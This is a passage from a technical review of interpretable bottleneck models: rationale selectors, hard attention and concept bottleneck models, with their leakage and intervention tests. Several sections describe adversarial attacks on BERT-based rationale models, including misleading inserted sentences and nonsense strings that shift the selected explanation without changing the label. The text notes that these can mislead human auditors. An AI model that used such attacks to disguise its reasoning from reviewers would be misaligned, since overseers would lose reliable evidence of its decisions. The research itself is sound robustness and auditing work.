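Because a classifier gives one answer per input, researchers can check whether the selector included a distractor each time. This is rarely possible from an agent's score, which combines the results of hundreds of decisions.

### Choosing a passage before classifying

A select-then-predict model classifies text in two stages:

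> text → selector keeps some words or sentences → predictor reads only those → label

Researchers call the kept text a rationale. A person can read it to see what the label was based on, and text outside it shouldn't be able to mislead the predictor. Chen, He and colleagues (2022) tested this protection in *Can Rationalization Improve Robustness?* by adding a sentence to each test input that didn't change the right answer. The models hadn't been trained on inputs with such additions. The selectors and predictors were separate copies of BERT, a widely used language model, and were compared with a single BERT that was given the whole text.

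Adding random words or an arbitrary Wikipedia sentence lowered scores by only 1 or 2 points, with or without selection. The harder test added a sentence that resembled the question. For example, when the model had to check the claim that Jennifer Lopez was married, the added sentence was "Jason Bourne was unmarried." The table gives scores before and after this addition, averaged over placing the sentence at the start and at the end. VIB and SPECTRA are select-then-predict models. VIB keeps the k highest-scoring pieces of text, and SPECTRA solves a small optimisation problem with a limit on length.

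| Dataset and task | Reads everything | VIB | SPECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER: does the passage support a claim? | 90.7 → 77.9 | 87.8 → 82.6 | 84.0 → 76.5 |
| MultiRC: is a proposed answer correct? | 70.7 → 63.0 | 65.4 → 63.6 | 63.8 → 63.3 |
| SQuAD: find the answer in the passage | 87.2 → 59.1 | 77.1 → 56.5 | 65.5 → 45.5 |
| Beer reviews: is the appearance good? | 93.8 → 59.5 | 93.8 → 88.0 | 95.4 → 89.7 |
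| Hotel reviews: is the hotel clean? | 99.5 → 79.3 | 94.0 → 59.3 | 94.5 → 51.3 |

(The SQuAD scores give credit for partly correct answers. The others are percentages of correct answers.)

Chen and colleagues judge robustness by how much the score drops under attack, and by that measure selection helped on four of the five datasets. After the attack, though, VIB scored clearly higher than the ordinary model only on FEVER and the beer reviews. It scored about the same on MultiRC and lower on SQuAD and the hotel reviews. On SQuAD, its score dropped less mainly because it started 10 points lower. On the beer reviews, the ordinary model fell below the 68.9% it would get by always giving the more common answer.

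Selection can backfire, as it did in the hotel reviews. The inserted sentence described something irrelevant, such as a car, as clean or dirty. VIB's selector had learned to pick words about cleanliness, and it picked the irrelevant "clean" or "dirty" 98.5% of the time. When the car was "old" or "new" instead, it picked the adjective half the time. In the beer reviews, it picked the adjective in a sentence about tea only 20.5% of the time. When a hard selector picks a distractor, the classifier receives only a few other words that could outweigh it, whereas a model that reads the whole review receives many more.

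The position of the sentence mattered as much as its wording. On SQuAD, VIB's score fell from 77.1 to 72.1 when the sentence came last and to 40.9 when it came first. Chen and colleagues suspect that selectors learn where the evidence usually is in their training texts. In a later study of other attacks, described below, insertions near the end did more harm on two datasets where the evidence tends to be there, which fits this explanation.

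### Training the selector to leave text out

For FEVER, people had marked which sentences contained the evidence. With the misleading sentence at the start of the passage, VIB's accuracy depended heavily on what it selected:

| What VIB selected | Share of inputs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence but not the inserted sentence | 32% | 91.1% |
| Both | 34% | 83.3% |
| Neither | 12% | 77.7% |
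| The inserted sentence but not the evidence | 22% | 73.6% |

The rows contain different claims, some probably easier than others, so the selection may not explain the whole gap. The model was also right more than 70% of the time without the marked evidence, which is odd. Perhaps it could predict the label from other sentences or from the wording of the claim. An auditor reading those selections would find a correct label without the evidence a person would want for it.

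Chen and colleagues also trained the selector on the human markings. It found more of the evidence, but on FEVER it also picked the inserted sentence in 88% of cases, compared with 56% before. They conclude that such supervision doesn't guarantee robustness, because the attack then lowered scores by more. However, the scores under attack hardly changed (81.4% compared with 82.6% on FEVER, and 56.5 both times on SQuAD). The drops grew mainly because the scores on unaltered text had risen.

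Training the selector to avoid irrelevant text did help. Chen and colleagues inserted two random Wikipedia sentences into each training passage and penalised the selector for choosing them. This reduced the accuracy drop on FEVER from 8.8 to 3.9 points for the model trained with human markings. For VIB trained without markings, accuracy under attack rose from 82.6% to 87.0%, and the share of inputs where it selected the evidence but not the inserted sentence rose from 32% to 65%.

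This is better evidence for the value of good selection than the table above, because the researchers changed the training and then measured the result. The random sentences didn't resemble the misleading ones, yet the selector learned to reject both. The same additions helped less for a BERT that read everything and learned to mark evidence as a side task, shrinking its drop from 14.8 to 13.1 points. Similarly, the masks used by Grooten and colleagues' agents helped much more when the training images contained varied distractions. On MultiRC, though, the same training reduced the marked-evidence model's drop by only 0.4 points.

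### When the passage changes but the label doesn't

The studies so far measured the accuracy of the label. In *Adversarial Attack for Explanation Robustness of Rationalization Models*, Zhang, Kong and colleagues (2024) looked for inputs that change which passage the model selects without changing the label. They added short strings of mostly meaningless words to the text and tested five select-then-predict models on five datasets, and all five models were vulnerable.

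When text was inserted into beer reviews, SPECTRA's accuracy fell only from 91.7% to 91.1%, but the overlap between the words it selected and those people had marked fell from 38.6 to 26.9 on a 100-point scale. It selected about half of the inserted words. Hand-written sentences like those of Chen and colleagues lowered accuracy from 91.1% to 76.9%, but overlap only from 38.3 to 37.0. Either measure can therefore fall sharply while the other barely changes.

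In many of the affected reviews, the selection moved to commas, full stops and other tokens without content, or to remarks unrelated to the beer's appearance. The label can stay the same because the selector and predictor learn together, and the predictor may have learned to get a label from words that mean nothing to a person. This risk follows from the proof that a selection can encode the answer.

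Accuracy does not fall in such a case, because the label is still right. But the passage is an auditor's main evidence of why the model chose that label. If a bank used such a model to sort complaints and asked staff to read the selected passage in each case, this kind of attack would leave them seeing punctuation where they had previously seen a reason. They might reject a sound decision, or they might stop expecting the passages to make sense and so miss a decision made on bad grounds. If they reviewed only the cases with wrong labels, they would never see the disturbed passages.

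The passage is still faithful in a narrow sense, because the predictor received only those words. But it no longer helps a person predict or judge what the model does, which is the purpose of an audit.

Zhang and colleagues found that neither a stronger text encoder nor training on human markings prevented the effect. Adversarial training meant to keep labels stable did not bring a significant improvement either. Their attack requires full access to a model, but strings found on one model also disturbed others, somewhat less strongly. The strings are obvious nonsense that a person reading the full text would notice, but someone who relies on the selection instead might miss them.

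### What hard attention costs in image recognition

Hard attention was slow to reach large image datasets. Elsayed, Kornblith and Le brought it to ImageNet in *Saccader* (2019). Their model takes six square patches, each 77 pixels wide, from an image 224 pixels wide, classifies each one separately and averages the results. A selector trained from scratch would rarely find a useful set of patches among the 361 possible positions, so they first trained it to visit positions in order of how strongly the classifier responded to them. They then rewarded it for correct labels.

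A test on 3,906 images makes it possible to split the cost in accuracy into two parts:

| Model | What it uses | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | The whole image at once | 76.7% |
| Saccader's base network | All patches, each judged separately | 72.0% |
| Saccader | Six selected patches | 70.1% |

Judging patches separately, before any are selected, causes most of the loss (4.7 points), probably because the network can't relate distant parts of an object to one another. Dropping all but six patches causes a further loss of 1.9 points. The networks also differ somewhat in size and design, so this split is approximate.

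With a stronger classifier and sharper images, accuracy rose to 75.0% while the classifier processed 29% of the image. When Elsayed and colleagues blacked out the selected patches, an ordinary network's accuracy fell more than when they blacked out patches chosen in other ways, which is good evidence that the selected patches matter for recognising the object. But they acknowledge that the selector has access to the entire image, so its choices remain hard to interpret.

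The 2026 patch selector of Rammohan and colleagues is more accurate than Saccader and keeps only 10% of the patches. Ordinary networks have also improved, so the gap is still about 6 points, much the same as the one between Saccader and ResNet-50. Researchers have reduced the amount of image needed more than the accuracy gap, and even this comparison slightly favors the newer model because of its side channel.

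Selection gave no useful protection against deliberate attacks. The appendix to *Saccader* reports tests with changes of at most 2/255 of the brightness range per pixel, too small for people to see. Two standard attacks reduced Saccader to 0.3% and 0.2% accuracy and ResNet-50 to 0.1% and 0.0%. These results go against some researchers' hope that looking at a few places, as the human eye does, would make a model naturally robust. An attacker doesn't have to move the selection, only alter the patches that the model will select anyway, and the classifier that reads them is an ordinary network with the usual weaknesses. For comparison, a network trained to resist attacks kept 42.6% accuracy against changes eight times as large.

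### Right answers from the wrong segment

Photographs seldom have a single correct place to look, which makes it hard to say when attention is wrong. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022) built a task with one correct place to look in each input, which is a mosaic of nine small pictures. One picture shows a car, a plane or a bird, and the other eight come from seven unrelated categories. The label gives the class of that one picture, but nothing in the training data indicates where it is in the mosaic. One network scores the pictures, and another classifies either a blend of them weighted by those scores or, with hard attention, only the highest-scoring picture.

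| Attention | Correct label | Top score on the correct tile |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 95.0% | 79.8% |
| Sparsemax (soft, but with exact zeros) | 95.8% | 91.4% |
| Hard | 92.1% | 87.6% |

The softmax row implies that in at least 15% of mosaics the model gave the right label while scoring a wrong tile highest. That is three quarters of the cases where the top tile was wrong, far more than it would get right by guessing among three labels. The correct tile presumably still had enough weight in the blend to determine the label. In these cases, an inspector who looked only at the top tile would be misled about why the model answered correctly.

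The corresponding minimum for hard attention is 4.5%, or about 36% of the cases with a wrong tile. That is close to what guessing would give. Hard attention made misleading explanations rarer but lowered accuracy by 3 points. Sparsemax did better on both measures, so a model may not need fully hard selection to get most of the benefit. In a variant that passed on processed features instead of the pictures, hard attention's accuracy fell to 74.5%, while the other methods stayed at around 95%.

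Pandey and colleagues also constructed small examples in which a soft-attention model labels everything correctly but focuses on the correct segment only about 67% to 70% of the time. They found three causes:

- The scoring network treats one class as background. If it gives planes a low score, a mosaic with a plane produces a blend of background tiles, and the classifier learns that such a blend means "plane".
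- The scoring network is too simple to tell the relevant tile from the others, and the classifier learns to compensate for its mistakes.
- The classifier is strong enough to read the label from an even blend of all nine tiles, so there is little pressure on the scores to improve.

Hard attention prevents the classifier from receiving a blend of tiles, but the selector can still consistently pick the wrong tile. If planes always score lower than background tiles, a hard selector passes a background tile whenever there is a plane, and the classifier can learn to label a frog in that tile as "plane".

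### Birds on the wrong backgrounds

Unlike these tests, the changed-background bird test of Koh and colleagues broke a correlation that the model had learned in training. Each species had appeared with one type of scene, and the test shuffled the scenes. The concept bottleneck model was 2.4 points less accurate than a standard network on the original photographs and 14.5 points more accurate on the shuffled scenes, though it still got almost half of the birds wrong there.

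The gain may come partly from the concept model's extra training labels, such as wing colour and beak shape, rather than from the bottleneck alone. A fairer comparison would be with a standard network that learns to predict the same concepts as a side task but doesn't have to base its decision only on them. Koh and colleagues found that this side task lowered a standard network's error further on ordinary data. If it also helped on shuffled backgrounds, the extra labels would explain part of the gain.

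A model may also derive a named concept from the wrong part of the image. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu et al., 2021) traced predictions back to the input and found that the concepts didn't correspond to anything meaningful there. A "wing colour" value, for example, might depend partly on the scene behind the bird.

### Corrections that fail on altered images

If a concept model misreads an unusual image, a person can in principle correct the concepts. In the basic design, each correction replaces the model's value for a concept with a constant, such as 1 for "present". Once a person has corrected every concept, the label predictor receives the same numbers for a blurred photograph as for a clear one, so it gives the same answer.

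Many newer models lack this guarantee because they let extra information through to make up for missing concepts. A concept embedding model (CEM), for example, computes two lists of numbers from the image x for each concept, v⁺(x) for "present" and v⁻(x) for "absent", and passes on

p · v⁺(x) + (1 − p) · v⁻(x)

where p is the predicted probability that the concept is present. A person who confirms the concept sets p to 1. This leaves v⁺(x), which still depends on the image. On clean images the extra information is useful. With only a quarter of the bird concepts, a CEM classified 74.4% of the birds correctly and a basic concept model 56.5%.

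Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, tested concept corrections on images that differ from the training data, such as images with random black and white specks. The noise makes v⁺(x) unlike anything the label predictor was trained on, and correcting p doesn't undo the change, a problem they call leakage poisoning. Even with every concept corrected, CEMs did much worse on noisy images than on clean ones.

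Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each list into a fixed part, the same for all images, and a part r⁺(x) that depends on the image:

v⁺(x) = fixed part + (1 − H(p)) · r⁺(x)

H(p) is the uncertainty of the concept prediction in bits. At p = 0.5 it equals 1, and the image-dependent part disappears. At p = 0.99 about 92% of that part remains. The design relies on the observation that concept predictions become less certain on noisy images, so it would not protect against an altered image that led to a confident mistake. Training also sometimes removes the image-dependent part at random, so that the label predictor learns to work without it.

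On a task that sorts face photographs into 256 classes using six named attributes as concepts, MixCEM reached 69.2% accuracy on clean images and 62.5% on noisy ones after all six attributes were set to their correct values. ProbCBM, which uses only fixed lists of numbers once a concept is corrected, reached 63.0% on both. The extra information MixCEM uses put it about 6 points ahead of ProbCBM on clean images, and it was only 0.5 points behind on noisy ones. On noisy animal photographs, with a tenth of the concepts, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report that MixCEM improved on the CEM by up to about 48%.

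Without corrections, MixCEM is not very robust. When noise affected 5% of the pixels in the bird task with fewer concepts, its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 29.7%, and the CEM's fell to 24.1%. The recovery depends on someone supplying correct concepts, up to 28 per bird. In the experiments these came from the dataset, which labels each bird with the concepts of its species, so supplying them comes close to supplying the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues acknowledge that a person looking at a badly damaged image might not be able to supply them.

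Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues also repeated the changed-background bird test. MixCEM beat the other models when the list of concepts was incomplete. With all concepts corrected and the backgrounds no longer matching, it was more than 10 points ahead of IntCEM, a version of the CEM trained specifically to benefit from corrections. But with the complete list and no corrections, ProbCBM did better than MixCEM. The researchers suggest that fixed lists block information unrelated to the concepts, including the background. If so, passing on less information protected ProbCBM from a misleading correlation, though it was less accurate than MixCEM on the ordinary bird photographs (68.2% against 76.5%).

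### Comparing the three kinds of robustness

The tests cover unfamiliar distractors, misleading correlations and deliberate attacks, and the benefit of a bottleneck varies as much within these groups as between them:

| Change to the input | Without a bottleneck | With a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated sentence added to a text | loses 1 to 2 points | loses 1 to 2 points |
| Backgrounds shuffled between bird species | 37.3% correct | 51.8% correct |
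| Misleading sentence added to a beer review | 59.5% correct | 88.0% correct (VIB) |
| Misleading sentence added to a hotel review | 79.3% correct | 59.3% correct (VIB) |
| Invisible change to a whole photograph | at most 0.1% correct | at most 0.3% correct |

The location of a change seems to matter more than whether someone intended it. A selector can leave out an added sentence, and does so if the sentence doesn't resemble what it has learned to select. A change that covers the whole photograph also alters the patches the selector needs, so the selector can't leave it out. Chen and colleagues chose added sentences because a selector can leave them out, and expected that stronger attacks, which use a model's gradients, would probably break all the models.

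In these tests, only concept models improved robustness to misleading correlations. People had decided in advance what those models should look for, whereas training rewards a selector for passing such correlations on.

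## Measuring what leaks through a concept layer

Concept models resisted misleading backgrounds because people had decided in advance what the models should look for. This protection depends on each concept value representing only the concept it is named for. A model can predict every concept correctly and still fail this condition, because its scores can also carry other information. Researchers measure this leakage in several ways, which can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

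### How a score for one concept reveals another

Take four equally common birds and an invented concept predictor:

| Bird | Black wings? | Long tail? | Score for "black wings" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | yes | no | 0.95 |
| Grackle | yes | yes | 0.75 |
| Gull | no | no | 0.05 |
| Tern | no | yes | 0.25 |

All four scores are on the correct side of 0.5, so a check of concept accuracy finds no mistakes. Yet the score also reveals the length of the tail, and therefore the species. This can happen without any pressure to encode the species, for example if the predictor gives less certain scores for the wings of long-tailed birds because the tail covers part of them. Espinosa Zarlenga credits Mahinpei and colleagues with showing in 2021 that a label predictor can use information in soft scores about other concepts or the task.

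In terms of mutual information, the true answer to "black wings?" reveals 1 bit about the species and nothing about the tail. The score reveals 2 bits about the species and 1 bit about the tail. Espinosa Zarlenga defines two kinds of leakage by this comparison, with Cᵢ for the true value of concept i, Ĉᵢ for what the model passes on and Y for the label:

task leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Y) > I(Cᵢ; Y)

inter-concept leakage: I(Ĉᵢ; Cⱼ) > I(Cᵢ; Cⱼ) for another concept j

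The right-hand sides are needed because true concepts are often related. Birds with a black crown usually have a black throat too, so a crown score that contains information about throat colour leaks only if it contains more of it than the true crown colour would.

Both definitions apply to one value at a time, so they can miss information encoded across several values. Suppose two scores each shift slightly up or down at random, but in the same direction for crows and in opposite directions for all other birds. Comparing the two shifts would identify every crow, even though neither score alone gives any extra information.

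### Training order and hard concepts

Whether a model uses the extra information depends partly on how the concept predictor g and the label predictor f learn:

| Training | What f learns from | Can f learn to read a hidden code? | Does the label's error change g? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | True concept values | No | No |
| Sequential | Scores from a finished g | Yes | No |
| Joint | Scores from g while g is still learning | Yes | Yes |

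An independent f is trained only on zeros and ones, so it treats the grackle's 0.75 as a weaker "yes". Sequential training lets f learn to connect that value with grackles, and joint training can also move the scores further apart to make the code easier to read. Leakage may explain some of joint training's advantage over independent training in Koh and colleagues' bird task, but joint training also lets f adapt to g's usual mistakes, which could reduce errors.

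Hard concepts remove the leakage in the four-bird example, since 0.95 and 0.75 both become "yes". *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports that soft concepts outperformed hard ones by 0.3 points on the bird dataset, which is within the variation between runs. The difference was 0.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points on CIFAR-100, a similar set of small photographs with 100 classes. The concept lists had between 112 and 892 concepts, and the difference could well be larger with a short list.

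The paper also introduces LC-CBM, a hard model that more than made up the accuracy lost on birds. LC-CBM estimates which of up to 200 groups an image belongs to, each representing a typical combination of concepts, such as black wings with a black body. When a person corrects one concept, the model updates the group probabilities and, through them, its predictions for the other concepts. LC-CBM classified 72.4% of the birds correctly, compared with 67.5% for the soft model. Five corrections raised this to 96.9%, while an ordinary hard model reached 76.8% after five. The gain is this large partly because the dataset's concept labels depend only on the species, so a few corrections rule out most of the 200 species.

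### Testing the output instead of the scores

Mutual information is hard to estimate for continuous values, so researchers also look for signs of leakage in a model's accuracy. If a model predicts labels more accurately than any predictor could from the true concepts alone, it must be using other information. In the four-bird example, the wing concept alone allows at most 50% accuracy, while the soft score allows 100%. The test can't rule out leakage, because a model can leak and still be no more accurate than the true concepts allow.

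Another test retrains the model after shuffling the concept labels between images, so that each photograph gets the concepts of some other photograph. The labels for the final task stay correct. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should now do no better than guessing. On CIFAR-100, where guessing gets 1%, *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* reports:

| Model | Correct concept labels | Shuffled concept labels |
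|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hard concepts | 62.0% | 1.0% |
| LC-CBM | 65.5% | 1.0% |
| Label-free CBM | 64.8% | 65.3% |

A stochastic CBM, which models how concept scores vary together, got 5.0% with shuffled labels. The label-free CBM takes its concepts from a language model and its concept labels from CLIP, and passes on continuous scores. Its accuracy evidently did not depend on whether the concepts matched the images. Similarly, random phrases had worked almost as well as meaningful ones in Wang and Paschke's flat models. The label-free method normally has a quality check that would have removed every shuffled concept, so the researchers had to switch it off for the test. A user would therefore have noticed concepts this bad through the check, but not from the accuracy of the labels.

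The hard models' result is reassuring for those training settings. A hard layer could still leak in other settings, since 892 yes/no values have ample room to encode extra information if training rewards it strongly enough.

Interventions give a third kind of evidence without retraining. If the label depends on what the concepts mean, correcting their values should raise accuracy. Correcting 50 randomly chosen concepts on CIFAR-10 raised LC-CBM's accuracy from 87.7% to 89.9% but lowered the label-free CBM's from 86.7% to 77.8%.

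### A near-zero score for a model that bypasses its concepts

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, built a benchmark with a known true rule. It consists of pictures of two types of fictional robots, "Glorps" and "Drents", distinguished by body parts such as the mouth, head and feet. One deliberately incomplete concept list named the six foot shapes that occurred in training but not the four others that appeared in the test, so every foot concept was "no" for 40% of the test robots.

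They measured leakage in each model's concept values and also ran a neat variant of the intervention test. They overwrote a concept's score with the model's own yes/no answer, so that 0.75 became a plain "yes". This corrects nothing. If accuracy drops, the model must have been using more than the yes/no answers, or the overwriting itself must have disturbed it. The last two columns give the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on the robots whose concepts they overwrote:

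| Model | Task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Own answers | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic CBM | 0.052 | 0.012 | 0.0 | +27.7 |
| CEM | 0.098 | 0.024 | −18.0 | +9.3 |
| ProbCBM | 0.108 | 0.041 | −17.7 | −6.7 |
| Energy-based CBM | 0.002 | 0.000 | −6.0 | +3.5 |

The energy-based model scores best of the four on leakage, based on a single training run. It learns how well images, concepts and labels fit together, and until someone intervenes, it predicts the label from the image rather than from its concepts. The concept values carry almost no extra information because the model doesn't use them to predict the label. In this report's terms, the model has a side channel instead of leakage. An auditor who relied on the leakage score would approve a model whose displayed concepts played no part in its decisions.

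The basic model shows the opposite mismatch. Its scores contain some extra information, but its label predictor was trained on true concept values, and replacing the scores with yes/no answers made no difference. An auditor therefore can't use a leakage score alone to find out what the label depends on, because the score only measures what the concept values contain.

Another experiment on the CEM shows the same distinction. Skirzyński and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the foot shape of the unfamiliar robots from the lists of numbers that the CEM passes on. It was right more than 99% of the time when trained on other unfamiliar robots, but only 30% to 90% of the time when trained on familiar ones. The information was present, but in a form that the CEM's own label predictor had never learned to use.

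On real images, the intervention test exposed a problem that label accuracy had concealed. Skirzyński and colleagues compared models using human-annotated concepts with label-free models:

| Task | Concepts | No corrections | All concepts corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions | Human-annotated | 69.0% | 83.8% |
| Skin lesions | Label-free | 69.7% | 68.8% |
| 25 bird species | Human-annotated | 39.6% | 70.6% |
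| 25 bird species | Label-free | 84.8% | 44.5% |

Someone choosing a bird model by accuracy would pick the label-free one, but its accuracy would fall by almost half if an expert then corrected its concepts. Although the figures come from one training run, the gap is very large.

### Making each value minimal

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the training objective. Ordinary training rewards the value zⱼ for containing all the information about concept cⱼ, which makes it sufficient. Nothing penalises zⱼ for containing more. In the worst case, it could encode the whole image and still satisfy the objective. They want each value to be minimal as well, so that once the concept is known, the value reveals nothing further about the image X:

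I(Zⱼ; X | Cⱼ) = 0

The method adds a penalty for any difference between zⱼ and the value predicted from the true concept alone. For a yes/no concept, the target is +3 for "present" and −3 for "absent", and the penalty grows with the squared distance from the target. The model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value, which blurs small differences.

Suppose the model in the four-bird example passes on log-odds, the unbounded values that a sigmoid function turns into scores. The crow's score of 0.95 then corresponds to log-odds of about 2.9, and the grackle's 0.75 to about 1.1. Their squared distances from +3 are 0.003 and 3.6, so training pushes the grackle's value up towards the crow's until the tail is no longer readable.

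The main benefit of a minimal model is that a correction has a clear meaning. The log-odds value for "certainly present" would be infinite, so designers usually correct a concept by setting it to a high value from the training data, such as the 95th percentile. The label predictor may associate that value with one particular species. In a minimal model, the correction sets the value to +3, the target for every bird with the concept. Almudévar and colleagues report that their models were easier to interpret and correct than existing alternatives. The penalty also works for concepts with several categories or a continuous range.

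If the concept list is incomplete, the penalty removes information that the label needs, and a strong penalty limits accuracy to what the named concepts allow. A weak penalty leaves some leakage in each concept, which can add up across concepts. With this amount of noise, an average squared distance of 0.1 from the target permits up to 0.07 bits of leakage per concept. Over 112 concepts, that comes to about 8 bits, slightly more than the 7.6 needed to identify one of 200 species. This is an upper limit, but values that look minimal individually might still identify the species together.

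### The case for allowing leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake. Concept lists are almost always incomplete, because annotation is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a future task will need. Lists generated by language models don't solve this, since bottlenecks built on them still tend to perform worse than ordinary networks, and specialised fields may have no model able to label their concepts. A strict bottleneck therefore has to lose accuracy, and user studies suggest that people care more about accuracy than about interpretability. A leaky model can still partly explain its decisions and accept corrections from an expert.

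He calls leakage benign if it fills the gap in the concept list without interfering with corrections. Each concept's representation must split into a part that an intervention overwrites, C̄ᵢ, and a remainder, Rᵢ. With R for all the remainders and C₋ᵢ for all concepts except i, the two conditions are:

sufficiency: I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C)

localisation: I(Y; C̄ᵢ | Rᵢ, Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y; Cᵢ | C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that the remainders contain everything the image reveals about the label beyond the named concepts. Localisation means that what concept i contributes to the label is only in the part a person can overwrite.

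To train for this, he adds an intervention loss, L_int. It is the error on the label after replacing every predicted concept with its true value and leaving the remainders alone. A short argument links the loss to sufficiency. If f is flexible enough, the lowest loss it can reach is the uncertainty about Y given the concepts and the remainders:

lowest L_int = H(Y | C, R) = H(Y | C) − I(Y; R | C)

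The data determine H(Y | C), so training can reduce the loss only by increasing I(Y; R | C), as sufficiency requires.

Localisation has no such proof. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that networks tend to learn simple solutions, and that using the supplied concept is simpler than encoding it again elsewhere. As evidence, he trained an ordinary network while overwriting 22 of its internal values with true concepts. Those values came to match the concepts even though they were never trained to predict them. Given one image with a concept and one without, the corresponding value was higher for the image with the concept about 81% of the time, where chance is 50%.

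His model with 22 bird concepts and 500 extra unlabelled values, known as a hybrid model, trained with the intervention loss. He compared it with the independently trained model, which had only the 22 concepts:

| Measure | Independent model | Hybrid model |
|---|---|---|
| Birds classified correctly | 47.6% | 73.3% |
| Concept accuracy (same pairwise measure as above) | 93.9% | 93.7% |
| Five largest weights per species shared with an independent model | 4.45 | 4.31 |

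Two independent models that differ only in their random starting point share 4.45 of the five, so by this measure the hybrid is almost as similar to an independent model as a second independent model is. Without the intervention loss, a hybrid shared only 2.01 of the five. The hybrid with the loss also did better across the range of corrections.

These results refute the claim that leakage necessarily makes a model unresponsive to correction, but the robot benchmark lends some support to the rest of the argument. With the incomplete list, the CEM classified 85.8% of the robots correctly before any corrections, and the basic model 77.6%. Correcting every selected robot's concepts brought the two much closer, to 87.6% and 85.7%, and neither did better than an ordinary network's 88%.

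If a model passes on only yes/no concepts, those concepts completely determine the label it chooses, so an inspector can reproduce even its mistakes, which leakage would prevent. Espinosa Zarlenga's argument is therefore less convincing when he says that with an incomplete list of concepts, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. The concepts on such a list can't fully explain why a bird belongs to its species, but they can explain why the model chose that label.

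### Would these measures reveal a hidden reason?

Suppose the hybrid's 500 extra values respond to water in the background, and the model labels a bird as a gull because of the water. If gulls in the test photographs are usually near water, label accuracy goes up. Concept accuracy stays the same, since the predictor still recognises wings and beaks. Correcting a concept still helps, because the label also depends on the concepts.

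The comparison of weights could miss it too. The hybrid's label predictor is linear, so it multiplies each value by a weight and adds the results. If five concepts each have a weight of 2 and range from 0 to 1, together they add at most 10 to the score for "gull". If each of the 500 extra values has a weight of 0.05 and rises by 1 when there is water, together they add 25. The water would then add more to the score than the concepts, even though the five largest weights all belong to concepts.

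The experiment suggests that something similar can happen with legitimate information. The two accuracies imply that the hybrid was right about at least 26% of the birds where the independent model was wrong. The models predicted the concepts equally well and gave most weight to nearly the same ones, so the hybrid was probably right in most of those cases because of its extra values. The interpretability measures hardly reflected the effect of these values.

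A more direct test would keep the 22 concept values fixed, replace the 500 extra values with those from another photograph and count how often the label changes. Replacing only the background of a photograph would then show whether the extra values depend on it. The accuracy ceiling can also show that a model uses information beyond its concepts, and Espinosa Zarlenga himself infers from the correction results that the hybrid probably leaks. But the ceiling does not show what the extra information is.

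He accepts that learning misleading correlations is a serious concern, but sets it aside as a problem of neural networks in general. That is a fair account of where the problem comes from, but people choose concept models partly to catch such correlations. Delfosse and colleagues, for example, found that their Pong agent was following the opponent's paddle. They could find this because every input to the agent's decision tree was named.

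### When a correct answer makes the label worse

Espinosa Zarlenga presents benign leakage as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be both accurate and open to correction, because the label predictor must also use the concepts properly. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (2026) that corrections can do harm even in a model that comes arbitrarily close to meeting both conditions.

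An invented X-ray model shows how this can happen. The label is whether the patient has a bone spur. A smudge on 10% of the images makes the model's concept predictor give the wrong answer. An extra value records the smudge, and the label predictor has learned to reverse the concept predictor's answer whenever the smudge is there, so the predicted labels are always right. If a radiologist corrects the bone-spur concept on the smudged images, the label predictor reverses the corrected answers, and all of those labels become wrong.

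Both conditions for benign leakage hold exactly in this example. The true concept already determines the label, so the extra value has no missing information to supply, and the concept value still provides the full 1 bit about the label once the smudge is known. Verghese and colleagues prove more generally that a correction can increase the squared error by any amount, even if localisation holds exactly and the shortfall in sufficiency is arbitrarily small.

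The intervention loss would discourage the double reversal, because it trains the model on fully corrected concepts. But a person using a model with 50 concepts will usually correct only a few, and the intervention loss doesn't cover those intermediate states. Verghese and colleagues therefore add a monotonic loss, which penalises any single correction that makes the label worse:

L_mono = average of max(0, label loss after one more correction − label loss before it)

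During training, a random set of concepts is corrected, followed by one more chosen at random. The penalty can change the extra values and the label predictor but not the concept predictor, so the model can't reduce the penalty by distorting its concepts.

They tested this on the bird photographs with 80 different lists of 50 concepts, training three hybrid models on each list and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. Without either added loss, correcting all 50 concepts raised the average label loss by 0.0198. With the intervention loss, full correction lowered it by 0.0019, but 91.2% of the orders passed through a state that was worse than no correction. Adding the monotonic loss reduced that share to 51.4%. Correction also tended to do more harm when the concept list left more of the task unexplained.

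The 91.2% sounds worse than it is, because it counts any rise in the average loss, however small. The largest rise along each order averaged 0.0054 with the intervention loss alone and 0.0004 with both losses. But these losses are averaged over many birds, and even when the average hardly moves, a correct answer can lead to a wrong label for individual birds, which would matter to a doctor correcting one patient's X-ray.

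Label accuracy stayed at about 78% in all three versions. The mean squared error of the concept predictions rose slightly, from 0.141 with neither loss to 0.146 with both. People don't correct concepts in random order, so the results may differ for a doctor who always starts with the most doubtful finding.

### Letting corrections reach the unnamed values

In the X-ray example, the radiologist's correction changes the concept but leaves the extra value as it was. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, designed a model in which a correction updates both. It extends the stochastic CBM by treating the named concepts and the unnamed residual values as parts of one joint bell-shaped distribution. From each image, the model predicts an average for every value and a table of how the values vary together. For one concept and one residual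 value, the update is

new residual average = old average + (covariance / variance of the concept) × (corrected concept − predicted concept)

If the covariance is 0.5, the variance is 1 and a correction moves the concept's log-odds from −1 to 3, the average residual value rises by 2. If the covariance is zero, the correction leaves the residual value unchanged. If the residual and the concept vary together too closely, the residual repeats the concept instead of capturing what the concept list leaves out. The design works best with a covariance between these extremes.

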